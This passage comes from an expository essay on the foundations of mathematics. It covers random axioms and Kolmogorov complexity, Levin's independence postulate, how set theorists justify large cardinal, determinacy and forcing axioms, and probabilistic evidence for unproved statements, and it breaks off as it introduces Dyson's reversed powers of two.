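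Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile", so probabilities that we can compute only in the limit are useless to us. This may be too harsh on logical inductors, which learn some patterns long before the proofs arrive. But their comparison with statistics is fair. Statisticians also use methods that are exact only with unlimited data, and they trust results from a finite sample when they know how quickly the error shrinks. For the believe-until-refuted rule, there is no computable bound on when the last correction will come.

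## Can chance or any physical process supply the missing truths?

Anyone can use coin flips to produce statements that are almost certainly true but that PA and ZFC can't prove. The statements concern *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of 0s and 1s. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short program can print it, but most strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

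### Tossing a coin for an axiom

Fewer than 2^(n−20) programs are shorter than n − 20 bits, and each outputs at most one string. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so fewer than one in 2^20 of them (about one in a million) has complexity below n − 20.

If we toss a coin 2 million times and write the results as a string x, we can assert that x has complexity at least 1,999,980. The assertion is true with probability above 1 − 2^−20, or more than 99.9999%. If it is false, it can be refuted, because some program shorter than 1,999,980 bits will eventually print x.

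In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that for every consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic there is a bound such that the theory never proves that a string's complexity exceeds it. The proof uses a search program:

1. Let B be a program that searches the proofs of a theory T for one that some string has complexity above 1,000,000, and prints that string.
2. B has to contain T's axioms, a proof checker and the number 1,000,000. Suppose that this takes 50,000 bits.
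3. If B found such a proof, it would print a string of complexity at most 50,000. The proved statement would be false, and T could refute it by writing out B's run.
4. So if T is consistent, it has no such proof.

Every theory has a bound of this kind, because putting a larger number k into B adds only about log₂ k bits to its length. T therefore can't prove the assertion about x, although anyone could produce it by tossing a coin once a second, without a break, for a little over three weeks.

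In *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, Shen (2011) considered adding such assertions to arithmetic as axioms. He allowed a margin of 1,000 bits instead of 20, which makes the chance of error less than 2^−1000. The new theory is stronger and almost certainly sound, but Shen showed that the added axioms don't help with any question chosen beforehand.

Suppose PA proves that at most one in a million strings of some length lack a certain property. We choose a string x of that length by tossing coins and add the axiom that x has the property. Suppose also that for more than one in a million of the strings, this axiom would let PA prove Goldbach's conjecture. We can list those strings, and PA can prove that at least one of them has the property, since there are too many for all of them to lack it. The conjecture follows whichever one it is, so PA already proves it without any coin tosses. If PA doesn't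 prove a statement, the chance that random axioms will let it do so is therefore no greater than the chance we accepted of adding a false axiom, which here is at most one in a million.

Random axioms may still shorten proofs. The argument above turns a proof that uses coin tosses into an ordinary one by combining a separate proof for every string on the list, and the list can be exponentially long. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) showed that if the conversion could always be done with only polynomial growth in proof length, then NP would equal PSPACE. Every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory would then have solutions that are quick to check, which few computer scientists expect.

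They also found that the axioms are weak because of how the coin picks the strings. If we add every true statement of the form "x has complexity above n" to PA, the resulting theory proves all true refutable-if-false statements. One such statement for each length is enough if we choose the strings in a special way. But we can add such a statement for most strings of every length and still have a weak theory.

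### Completing a theory at random

We could also toss coins to choose directly between a sentence and its negation. A *completion* of PA is a consistent theory that includes PA and, for each sentence of arithmetic, contains either that sentence or its negation. The set of all arithmetical truths is one completion, and each of the infinitely many others contains some falsehoods.

A 1956 theorem rules out getting the truths themselves by chance. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that if a program with access to coin tosses has a positive probability of producing a particular infinite sequence, an ordinary program can produce that sequence too. If the probability is positive, it exceeds one half after some finite run of tosses. An ordinary program can start from that run, simulate all the ways the tosses could continue, and output each bit as soon as continuations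 with a total probability above one half agree on it. No ordinary program can produce the list of arithmetical truths, so a randomised program has probability zero of producing it.

The theorem applies only when there is a single right answer. No program can output an infinite sequence whose beginnings are all nearly incompressible, but coin tosses almost always produce one. PA has many completions, so we might hope that chance would find one.

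Chance can complete some theories that no program can. Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, pointed out an artificial theory R that random choices complete with 99% probability. We can build a theory like this from incompressible sequences. Its basic sentences are B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, where Bₙ means that the nth bit of some unspecified sequence is 1. Whenever a search finds a string that some program at least seven bits shorter can print, we add the axiom that the sequence doesn't begin with that string. The programs must be written in a code that shows where each one ends. The excluded sequences have a total probability of at most 1/128, so if we toss a coin for each n to choose Bₙ or its negation, we get a consistent completion more than 99% of the time. A program can't do this, because long beginnings of any sequence it generates have much shorter descriptions, and the axioms exclude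 them.

For PA, however, Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that a randomised program has probability zero of producing a completion. Levin derives the same result from a theorem by Frank Stephan. Stephan showed that if a program can compute a completion of PA from a random sequence of tosses, then a program can also compute from that sequence which programs halt. The answers to all halting questions form one particular sequence that no deterministic program can produce, so by the theorem of de Leeuw and his colleagues, a randomised program has probability zero of producing it.

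Producing an infinite completion is a lot to ask, but the chances are also tiny for a finite part of one. Let A be a randomised program that answers "yes" or "no" for every string of n bits. We can build a program P that goes through these strings in order, as follows:

1. At each string, P computes rising lower estimates of two probabilities. One is that A agrees with all of P's earlier answers and answers "yes" here. The other is the same with "no".
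2. When either estimate exceeds 2^−n, P gives the opposite answer and moves on.
3. Each of P's answers eliminates more than 2^−n of the probability that A agrees with P. So P gives fewer than 2^n answers and waits forever at some string.
4. At that string neither probability exceeds 2^−n. A therefore agrees with all of P's answers with probability at most 2/2^n.

Any completion of PA decides the sentence "P answers yes" for each of the strings, and decides it correctly wherever P answers, because PA can verify P's run. So A's chance of matching any completion on these sentences is at most 2/2^n, which is less than 2 in 10^30 for n = 100. Levin's version combines all randomised programs into one, so a single P works against all of them, up to a constant factor.

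This is still far better than guessing 2^n answers separately, and a program can come close to it by guessing one number. Suppose we want to know which of 2^n programs halt. If we are told how many do, we can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The number lies between 0 and 2^n, so about n bits are enough to specify it and answer all 2^n questions, and a random guess is right with probability 1/(2^n + 1).

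### Information that computation and chance can't create

Levin wanted to rule out other methods too, including whatever mathematicians do when they find new axioms evident, so he needed a measure of what a completion contains, however it was produced. The *mutual information* of two strings is the number of bits we save by describing them together instead of separately. It equals K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), where K is complexity. Two copies of the same random 1,000-bit string have about 1,000 bits of mutual information, while two strings from separate coin tosses almost certainly have very little.

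Processing a string can't increase its information about another string, beyond a small amount that depends on the program's length. Adding random bits rarely helps either, since the chance of gaining k bits of information about a given target is at most about 2^−k. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, Levin compared this to torturing an uninformed witness, which can't give information about the crime.

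The target in Levin's theorem can be Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program halts if coin tosses supply its bits. The first n bits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Levin proved that the answers any completion of PA gives to questions of about n bits have nearly n bits of mutual information with the first n bits of Ω, with a shortfall that grows only like the logarithm of n. A whole completion therefore has infinite information about Ω. Levin compared such a sequence to a password, because nobody can guess a substantial part of it.

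This holds even for completions full of falsehoods, and even for completions from which no program can compute Ω. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, explain how a completion can have information about Ω that no program can extract. For some completions, Ω still looks completely random to a program that can consult the completion. To extract the information, the program would also need the Kolmogorov complexity of the completion's initial segments, which it can't compute. "Having information about Ω" is therefore a weaker condition than it sounds, and the theorem depends on this particular definition of information.

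### From dice to the physical world

The theorem and the conservation law together rule out any mixture of computation and chance. Levin proposed the *Independence Postulate* to rule out everything else. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate a sequence Y in the physical world. Under the postulate, the mutual information of X and Y is less than n + k + c, where c is a small constant.

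X and Y can each be much longer than this. In Levin's example, X is the set of all true arithmetical statements of fewer than 10^10 symbols, and Y is the library of all mathematical publications. Each can be specified by a short phrase, so according to the postulate, the library has very little information about the set of truths, even though mathematicians wrote it to record truths.

The instructions matter because a large enough collection can contain every string of a given length. A library of every possible million-bit book would contain the first million bits of Ω, but the directions to that book would be about as long as the book itself. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) shows that the same is true for any long beginning of Ω.

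Levin's case for the postulate is inductive:

1. When we explain a complicated process, we reduce it to simpler ones.
2. The reductions use deterministic models and random models, and neither kind can increase information about a mathematical target.
3. So if a complicated process produced unlimited information about such a target, some elementary process would have to be producing it too, and nothing simpler could explain that process.
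4. We have no reason to expect such a source, so we can postulate that none exists.

Levin admitted that nobody can rule out such a source or prove the postulate. He compared the postulate to the principle that we can't generate power from uniform heat. The comparison is reasonable, but physicists and engineers have tested the principle about heat for two centuries, while the evidence for the postulate is mostly that our successful models of nature have been computable or random. Levin noted that quantum amplitudes work somewhat differently from probabilities, but he didn't expect any future physics to supply information of this kind.

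Leonid Levin had written that completing arithmetic is impossible whatever methods we allow. In 2003, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, the logician Stephen Simpson objected in *message from Leonid Levin* that this couldn't be literally true, because the methods could include an oracle for the halting problem. Levin replied in *Message from Leonid Levin* that he did mean it literally, and that he would allow even the oracle at Delphi but would doubt any inside information its priestesses claimed to have. Simpson's objection is mathematically correct, since a program with a halting oracle could complete Peano arithmetic, but Levin was claiming that no such oracle exists in the world.

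Porter (2015), in *Mutual Information, the Independence Postulate, and Depth*, accepted the theorem but not the argument that Levin built on it. Some physicists and philosophers think a physical process might compute what no program can. The independence postulate rules this out, and Porter thought so strong a conclusion needed more support. He also asked for a principled reason to deny that sequences like Ω are physically obtainable, given that a machine that keeps revising its answers converges to them. A fairly good reply is that a machine can run a limit-computable method, but on any given date its memory holds only the result of a finite computation, never the completed sequence. A short program and the date are enough to describe that result, so it has little information about Ω.

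The postulate is also awkward for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some world. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) considers measuring the spins of a million electrons. In one of the resulting worlds, the recorded results are the first million bits of Ω, and people there could find the record with a short address. One might reply that a full address must also specify the world, which takes about a million more bits. Levin's wording doesn't make clear whether the address has to include this.

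### A short axiom can still settle a great deal

Even if the postulate is true, it restricts only large amounts of information. A table of verdicts on every n-bit question has 2^n entries but needs to contain only about n bits of information about Ω. Even with one entry on every atom in the observable universe, n would be less than 300. The postulate probably allows that much information, since defining Ω and giving the table's location could easily take several hundred bits.

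The postulate places a much stricter limit on any device that correctly answers every arithmetical question. We could ask such a device whether at least half of all million-bit programs halt, then halve the remaining range with each further question. After about a million questions, we would know exactly how many halt. That number has about a million bits of information about Ω, and it would fit in a small computer file with a short address. The postulate therefore implies that no such device exists.

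"PA is consistent" takes at most a few thousand bits to write out in the language of arithmetic, so it can't carry more information than that about anything. The postulate doesn't prevent mathematicians from finding such a true axiom, whether by a lucky guess or otherwise. Nor does it prevent them from finding that induction up to ε₀ is acceptable and using it to prove Goodstein's theorem.

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem does not show that a theory's complexity limits its power, though many writers have read it that way. In *On Interpreting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, Raatikainen (1998) showed that the bound in the theorem depends on how we number programs, and that for any given theory, however strong, we can choose a numbering that makes the bound zero. Chaitin also suggested that ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem, but PA proves "n + 1 = 1 + n" for every number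 n, and as Calude and Jürgensen note, the complexity of these theorems grows without limit. They proposed subtracting a sentence's length from its complexity to rescue Chaitin's idea, but *On Chaitin’s Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) reports that nobody has yet found a satisfactory measure.

A short axiom stating the halting count can settle many halting questions. In the statement "exactly d of the 40-bit programs halt", the number d takes only about 40 bits to write. If the statement is true and we add it to PA, the new theory settles whether each of about a trillion programs halts. If d is too large, the statement is false, but we could wait forever for the missing programs to halt without learning that. Someone guessing d would need about a trillion attempts to have a good chance of finding the right value, and would still need a way to recognise it.

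Levin's argument therefore counts against Gödel's hope that axioms which become evident one after another could settle every clear mathematical question. It leaves open whether such axioms could settle all the questions that mathematicians will ask. Those questions are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, and many of their answers may follow from a few short axioms.

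## How do mathematicians choose axioms that go beyond the ones they have?

A new axiom lets mathematicians prove statements that their old axioms left undecided, so they can't justify it by proving it from the old ones. Gödel described two other kinds of support in "What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?" (1947, revised 1964). An axiom may follow from the concept of set, or mathematicians may come to believe it because of its consequences.

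### Concept and consequences

On the *iterative concept* of set, sets form in stages, starting with the empty set, and each later stage contains every set whose members appeared earlier. ZFC describes this process, but Gödel thought the concept also suggests axioms about how far the stages go. Koellner's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) quotes him as saying that such axioms "only unfold the content of the concept of set". Philosophers call this kind of support for an axiom *intrinsic*.

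*Extrinsic* support comes from an axiom's success, by which Gödel meant above all its "verifiable" consequences. *Two philosophical applications of algorithmic information theory* quotes his definition of these as statements that mathematicians can also prove without the axiom, but with more difficulty. He thought an axiom might have so many such consequences, and solve so many problems, that mathematicians would have to accept it at least as firmly as physicists accept a well-established theory.

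Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, argue that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic support for an axiom isn't sharp. One reason to agree is that a consequence often counts in an axiom's favour because it already seemed plausible, and that plausibility may come from the concept of set.

Gödel also linked beauty with truth. Došen and Adžić (2016), in *Gödel on Deduction*, quote a sentence from his unpublished notes of the early 1940s: "The truth is what has the simplest and the most beautiful symbolic expression." They also quote a late remark that the part of mathematics we see perfectly seems beautiful. The philosopher Hao Wang reconstructed this remark from incomplete notes of his conversations with Gödel and warned that he might be mistaken about what Gödel said.

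Došen and Adžić add that mathematics cannot be beautiful but incorrect, because its beauty would be false. Poincaré's elegant mistakes seem to be counterexamples. Someone could reply that those ideas only appeared beautiful, but then we would have to know whether an idea is true before we could tell whether its beauty is real, so beauty would not help us choose axioms.

Gödel sometimes used "aesthetic" to mean something close to self-evidence. In a logic course in 1939, he said that Bertrand Russell's axioms were open to objections "from the aesthetic point of view" because axioms should be simpler and more evident than the theorems, while Russell had to prove the very simple law "if p, then p" from other axioms.

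### Larger and larger infinities

*Large cardinal axioms* assert that certain enormous infinite sizes exist. The smallest of the usual ones are inaccessible cardinals. An uncountable size κ is inaccessible if every set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and if the union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, is also smaller than κ. So we can't reach κ from below by collecting all the subsets of a set or by taking such unions.

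An axiom about such a remote object proves something new about ordinary numbers:

1. Suppose that κ is inaccessible. Then the sets that form before stage κ satisfy every axiom of ZFC.
2. A theory that is true of some collection of objects can't prove a contradiction, so ZFC is consistent.
3. ZFC with the axiom "there is an inaccessible cardinal" therefore proves that ZFC is consistent. ZFC can't prove this unless it is inconsistent.

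Arithmetic statements proved using inaccessible cardinals can be true even if those cardinals don't exist. Some of these statements, if false, have a counterexample that can be verified by calculation. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove such a statement if it is false, because the theory could also prove that the counterexample is correct, and so refute the statement. So to trust a proof of such a statement, we need only believe that the theory is consistent.

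Harvey Friedman looked for less artificial examples. He found a statement in a subject he calls Boolean relation theory that is equivalent, over a weak theory, to the claim that whenever ZFC with certain cardinals beyond the inaccessible ones (Mahlo cardinals) proves that a program halts, the program does halt.

Gödel thought that inaccessible and Mahlo cardinals have intrinsic support. One argument for them uses *reflection*, the idea that the universe of sets is too rich for any property to single it out. If the whole universe has some property, then the sets formed by some stage, taken together, have it too. The logician William Tait argued that intrinsic support extends no further than reflection principles. If he is right, most of the larger cardinals need extrinsic support. Bagaria and Ternullo (2023), in *Intrinsic Justification for Large Cardinals and Structural Reflection*, examine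 whether more general forms of reflection could justify these larger cardinals too.

Large cardinal axioms also fall into a surprisingly neat order of strength. Roughly, one theory is at least as strong as another if it can interpret the other's language so that all the other's theorems become provable. For theories like ZFC, this is equivalent to proving all of the other's theorems that would be refutable if false. Logicians can construct pairs of theories in which neither is at least as strong as the other, but Koellner finds that this generally doesn't happen with theories that arise in ordinary mathematics, even when they come from unrelated fields.

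Two natural theories may disagree about infinite sets, but the stronger one proves every refutable-if-false statement that the weaker one proves. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) describes this as convergence at the level of arithmetic, and counts the ability of large cardinal axioms to decide arithmetical statements as support for them. The pattern is impressive, but nobody has defined "natural", so a sceptic may suspect that logicians withhold the word from theories that would break the pattern.

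### Natural ideas that failed

The German logician Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on an axiom he called Basic Law V. It implies that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it, which sounds like part of what "set" means. In 1902 Russell considered the property of being a set that isn't a member of itself. The set of all such sets would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't, so Frege's system was inconsistent.

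The philosopher W. V. Quine avoided this contradiction in 1937 with a rule about symbols. In his theory, New Foundations, a condition defines a set if we can number its variables so that, wherever "x is a member of y" occurs, the number of y is one higher than the number of x. "x is not a member of x" fails this test because x would need two different numbers. The rule looks like a trick because it isn't based on a picture of sets forming in stages. The theory has a set of all sets. In 1953 Ernst Specker showed that the theory contradicts the axiom of choice, which lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Logicians doubted for decades that New Foundations was consistent. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have now proved that it is and checked the proof in Lean.

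Frege's law seemed natural but was contradictory. Holmes and Wilshaw proved that New Foundations is consistent, which shows that an axiom can be consistent even if it seems as ugly and contrived as Quine's rule. Their proof gives no reason to think that New Foundations is true of sets.

A later proposal failed because it extended a successful pattern too far. An *elementary embedding* maps one collection of sets into another so that every statement true of the original sets is also true of their images. Measurable cardinals, which are far larger than the first inaccessible cardinal, come from embeddings of the whole universe of sets into part of it. Set theorists obtain stronger axioms by requiring that part to contain more of the universe. In the 1960s William Reinhardt proposed the obvious limit, an embedding of the universe into itself that moves at least one set.

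Kenneth Kunen soon proved, using the axiom of choice, that no such embedding exists. Cantor's Attic's *The Kunen inconsistency* calls this theorem a hard upper bound on the hierarchy. *On the consistency of ZF with an elementary embedding* (Schlutzenberg, 2024) reported that nobody had found a proof without choice. *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF* (McCallum, 2026) announced one in January. In September, however, *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (Lücke and Poveda, 2026) still derived results from the hypothesis that cardinals of this kind are consistent with the other axioms.

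### Infinite games

The best example of extrinsic support concerns infinite games. Two players take turns naming natural numbers forever, producing an infinite sequence that we can treat as a real number. Before play begins, they fix a set A of sequences. The first player wins if the sequence they produce is in A, and otherwise the second player wins. The set A is *determined* if one player has a strategy that always wins.

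The axiom of choice implies that some sets aren't determined, but the proof doesn't define one explicitly. *Projective determinacy* is the axiom that every projective set is determined. To obtain the projective sets, we start with simple sets in spaces of several dimensions and repeatedly take shadows (as when a solid casts a shadow on a plane) and complements (everything outside a set).

In the early twentieth century, mathematicians asked whether every projective set is Lebesgue measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined size that generalises length and area. Not all sets do. Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to cut a ball into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. The pieces can't all have volumes, or the total volume would have stayed the same.

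Nikolai Luzin said in 1925 that "one will never know" whether all projective sets are measurable. He was right if we use only ZFC. Gödel showed that a simple non-measurable projective set exists if every set is *constructible*, meaning that it can be built in stages that each add only sets definable from earlier ones. This assumption, V = L, is consistent if ZFC is. Robert Solovay showed in 1965 that all projective sets could also be measurable, provided that an inaccessible cardinal is consistent with ZFC. The question also matters in ordinary analysis. *Any function I can actually write down is measurable, right?* (2025) gives explicit formulas for functions whose measurability cannot be decided in ZFC but is settled by large cardinal axioms.

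Projective determinacy implies that every projective set is measurable, but it had almost no intrinsic support. Maddy (1988), in *Believing the axioms II*, quotes the leading researchers Yiannis Moschovakis and Donald Martin denying that a slightly stronger version was self-evident. She found that its defence had been purely extrinsic until mathematicians connected it with large cardinals.

Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin made that connection in the mid-1980s. Martin and Steel proved that projective determinacy holds if there are infinitely many *Woodin cardinals*, a kind of large cardinal defined by embeddings. All three proved that the stronger version holds if there is also a measurable cardinal above all of these. That version covers every set of reals in L(ℝ), the sets we can build up in definable steps from the real numbers. Woodin also proved a near converse, that projective determinacy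 is equivalent to the existence, for every n, of a suitably well-behaved smaller universe with n Woodin cardinals.

An axiom about games thus turned out to be closely related to an axiom about enormous sets. Large cardinals had already passed a test of the kind Gödel wanted. In 1970 Martin used a measurable cardinal to prove determinacy for a class of sets that includes all the *Borel sets*, which we build from open sets using complements and countable unions. Four years later he proved the Borel case in ZFC alone. A disproof in ZFC would have shown that measurable cardinals are inconsistent with ZFC.

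Even a contradictory axiom can have true consequences. In 1979 Woodin derived projective determinacy from assumptions that contradict the axiom of choice and may also contradict the remaining axioms. If they do, his derivation gives no support to determinacy, because an inconsistency implies everything. Later proofs from weaker assumptions do support it, because those assumptions have so far shown no sign of contradiction.

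### What taste contributes

Set theorists praise axioms for being natural, unifying different fields, and allowing a rich universe. For determinacy, some of this praise is a matter of taste and some is supported by theorems.

*Uniformization* means taking a set of points in the plane and choosing one point from each vertical line that meets it, so that the chosen set is no more complicated than the original. The projective sets come in levels, each with two classes, Σ and Π, and the complement of a set in one class is in the other. ZFC proves that uniformization works for Π at level 1 and for Σ at level 2. If we add projective determinacy, the class for which it works keeps alternating at higher levels. If we add V = L instead, it works for Σ at every level from 2 upwards. Koellner reports that many specialists find the alternating pattern a plausible continuation. This is a judgement of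 taste, and a weak one, because a pattern that stays with Σ is also simple.

The next step in Koellner's argument is a theorem, so it doesn't depend on taste. Woodin proved that if every set of reals in L(ℝ) is measurable and has one other regularity property, and if uniformization holds for a certain class of those sets, then every set of reals in L(ℝ) is determined. Anyone who accepts these consequences of determinacy must therefore accept determinacy itself. Koellner calls results like this *recovery theorems*. He contrasts them with physics, where researchers can never show that their data logically imply a theory, since incompatible theories may fit the same data.

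A recovery theorem can't persuade someone who rejects the consequences, as a supporter of V = L would. Most set theorists reject V = L because it is restrictive. Dana Scott showed, for example, that it rules out measurable cardinals. The preference for a richer universe is only partly aesthetic, since someone who believes in measurable cardinals can still study L as part of a larger universe and keep every theorem about it.

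Koellner thinks the strongest argument for determinacy is that so many theories imply it. Two theories that contradict each other, one of them based on the Proper Forcing Axiom, both prove that every set of reals in L(ℝ) is determined. He thinks all sufficiently strong natural theories may do so. But we can get a very strong theory that refutes projective determinacy by combining V = L with the axiom that ZFC plus infinitely many Woodin cardinals is consistent. To keep the claim, Koellner has to call this theory unnatural. That is a reasonable description, since the theory's strength comes from cardinals that it doesn't allow to exist, but it makes the claim depend heavily on what counts as natural.

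*Pluralists* accept all these theorems but deny that determinacy is objectively true. They see an axiom that makes analysis pleasant as a practical choice, like a good notation. The logicians Solomon Feferman and Saharon Shelah hold such views, while Martin, Steel and Woodin disagree. The dispute doesn't affect the refutable-if-false statements provable from ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals, because the theory based on V = L proves them too.

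### How many real numbers are there?

Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. The *continuum hypothesis* is his conjecture that no set of reals has a size between these two. The size of the natural numbers is written ℵ₀, and the next infinite sizes are ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. In this notation, the hypothesis is that there are exactly ℵ₁ reals.

Gödel showed that ZFC can't refute the hypothesis, because it holds in L, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC can't prove it. Cohen invented *forcing*, a method for adding new sets to a universe while controlling which statements become true. Neither L nor Cohen's extensions change the natural numbers, so adding the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC gives no new theorems of arithmetic.

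Gödel expected new axioms to refute the continuum hypothesis, and he had hoped that large cardinals would settle it. Azriel Levy and Solovay found that they can't, because a small forcing can make the hypothesis true or false without destroying the usual large cardinals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* notes the irony that Gödel chose as his test case the exact point where his programme fails, since these axioms settle essentially all the simpler questions.

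*Forcing axioms* are a rival approach, based on richness. Roughly, under the axiom Martin's Maximum, if a well-behaved forcing could add an object that meets ℵ₁ requirements, then such an object already exists. This implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers, so the continuum hypothesis is false. Woodin's axiom (∗), which mathematicians had obtained by forcing over a universe in which determinacy holds, has the same consequence. For decades nobody knew whether the two axioms were compatible.

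In *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (∗)* (2019, published 2021), Asperó and Schindler proved that a slightly strengthened form of Martin's Maximum implies (∗). *Strong forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (2023) describes the result as connecting a geometric approach with an algebraic one. The same kind of unity supports determinacy, but it is weaker evidence here. Asperó and Schindler themselves quote the set theorist Menachem Magidor's remark that both axioms have the same motivation, that "the universe of sets is rich". Someone who doesn't share that intuition can accept the theorem and reject both axioms.

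Around 2000 Woodin argued that the continuum hypothesis is false, but he later developed a programme that would make it true. He hopes to find an axiom, V = Ultimate L, that describes a universe as orderly as L but with room for all the known large cardinals. In 2013 Scientific American reported that scholars at a Harvard meeting largely agreed that the two main candidates for extending ZFC were forcing axioms and V = Ultimate L. Forcing axioms are attractive for their richness and V = Ultimate L for its order, but they give opposite answers to the continuum hypothesis, so at most one of them is true.

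Hamkins argues in *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* that we shouldn't expect a single answer, because there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe. The continuum hypothesis holds in some universes and fails in others, and he considers our detailed knowledge of how it varies to be the solution. His view explains why set theorists find both kinds of universe so easy to work with. But forcing also produces universes that differ on many other questions, and someone could reply that being able to describe these universes doesn't make them all equally real.

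### Axioms that conflict

Recent work on very large cardinals threatens Woodin's programme. *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke, 2024) introduced *exacting cardinals*, which are defined using a weakened form of the embeddings that Kunen ruled out. Kunen's argument doesn't apply to the new embeddings because they start from a collection that resembles some stage of the universe but leaves out certain sets. *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025) greatly lowered the estimate of how strong an axiom is needed to prove exacting cardinals consistent. They are now known to be consistent if some older large cardinal axioms are.

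Exacting cardinals threaten the Ultimate L programme because of their effect on HOD, the collection of sets that can be defined using only ordinals and whose members, members of members and so on can be defined in the same way. Woodin proved that if there is an *extendible* cardinal, a kind of large cardinal, the universe is either very close to HOD or very far from it. His HOD Conjecture is that ZFC proves it is close. An exacting cardinal above an extendible one would put the universe far from HOD. If ZFC is consistent with the existence of two such cardinals, the HOD Conjecture is false, and so is a conjecture on which the Ultimate L programme relies.

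Joan Bagaria told IFLScience, in *Oops newly discovered infinities might have broken the mathematical universe*, that many people had thought the HOD Conjecture was probably true. It was still open as of September 2026. Aguilera and colleagues showed that the troublesome arrangement is consistent if certain cardinals that contradict the axiom of choice are consistent with the other axioms. McCallum's proof, if correct, would remove this reason for thinking the arrangement is consistent. If the conjecture is false, the continuum hypothesis could still be true, but Woodin's argument for it would be undermined.

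Gabriel Goldberg questioned the evidence for exacting cardinals above extendible ones. He and Douglas Blue defined a stronger notion, *cover exacting* cardinals, and Goldberg argued that most of the reasons for finding exacting cardinals natural apply to it too. Each notion seems consistent by itself, but Blue and Goldberg proved that no cover exacting cardinal can lie above an extendible one. In *On cover exacting cardinals* (November 2026), Lücke and Poveda used a simpler argument to prove the same for a much weaker kind of cardinal in place of the extendible one.

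Two axioms can each look natural and be consistent, yet contradict each other. Set theorists therefore can't accept every large cardinal axiom that looks natural and seems consistent, though axioms that contradict each other can still be comparable in strength.

### Is agreement only shared training?

Set theorists who find the same axioms natural have usually read the same books and learned from the same small group of people, so they may agree only because of how they were taught. The Russian mathematician Andrey Markov objected that making intuitive clarity the test of mathematical truth would be "the complete triumph of subjectivism".

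In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2026) imagines that the founders of calculus had worked out a precise theory of infinitely small numbers. Later mathematicians would have wanted to know that there is essentially only one number system of the right kind, and the continuum hypothesis can guarantee this. They might then have come to regard it as an obvious axiom. If so, its present status depends partly on the order in which people made mathematical discoveries.

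In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Koellner uses the Hydra theorem to answer the objection that judgements of what is evident merely reflect training. Hercules fights a many-headed monster that grows new heads, according to fixed rules, whenever he cuts one off. He always wins eventually, but PA can't prove this. Koellner expects that newcomers won't believe it without a proof, but that once they understand the ordinals up to ε₀, they will accept that these ordinals can't decrease forever and won't look for something more basic to prove it from. If he is right, people without the relevant training share the judgement that the second statement is more evident. He reports no experiment, though, and the test would be hard to extend from ε₀, a relatively small ordinal, to Woodin cardinals, because hardly anyone outside set theory could have an opinion about them.

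A better reply is that the theorems connecting these axioms don't depend on anyone's taste. No training could have ensured that infinite games and large cardinals would fit together. But the theorems only transfer plausibility from one statement to another, so some plausibility has to come from elsewhere. People with the same training also disagree, as Feferman and Woodin did although both knew the mathematics, and Woodin changed his own mind about the continuum hypothesis. So training doesn't determine the verdict, but these disagreements also make it harder to rely on expert agreement.

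Consistency is easier to test than existence. Russell refuted Frege's law with one short argument, and Reinhardt's proposal was refuted within a few years. Set theorists have studied Woodin cardinals closely for about four decades without finding a contradiction. One could still turn up, since there is no computable bound on how long we might have to look. But if there is none, every refutable-if-false statement that these axioms prove is true, even if set theorists believe in the cardinals only because their teachers did.

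## When is a probabilistic argument good evidence for an unproved statement?

Mathematicians are confident of many statements that nobody has derived from any axioms. They often treat definite numbers, such as the primes or the digits of 2^1000, as if they were random, and estimate how many exceptions to expect. The estimate is good evidence for a statement if the expected number is very small and nobody has overlooked a connection between events assumed to be unrelated. The expected number is usually easy to calculate, but it is much harder to be sure that there are no hidden connections.

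### Multiplying probabilities

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. To estimate the number of twin primes up to N, we need the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime. The usual first step is to multiply the two separate probabilities, as we would for any two events when we don't know how they are related. Christiano and colleagues call this the *presumption of independence*. It gives about N/(ln N)² pairs, which grows without limit as N grows.

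We can then correct for the connections we know about. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Correcting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers the estimate again, but all the known corrections together still raise it by about 30%.

The same first step suggests, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, and the probability drops to 0. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the calculated probability allows for chance but not for connections that nobody has noticed yet. Such estimates must therefore stay open to revision, unlike a valid proof, which stays valid whatever else we learn.

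### Powers of two written backwards

The physicist Freeman Dyson (2005), in *What do you believe is true even though you cannot prove it?*, wanted a statement that is true, unprovable and easy to understand. He chose this one: if we write a power of two backwards, we never get a power of five. His reason for believing it comes down to a short calculation:

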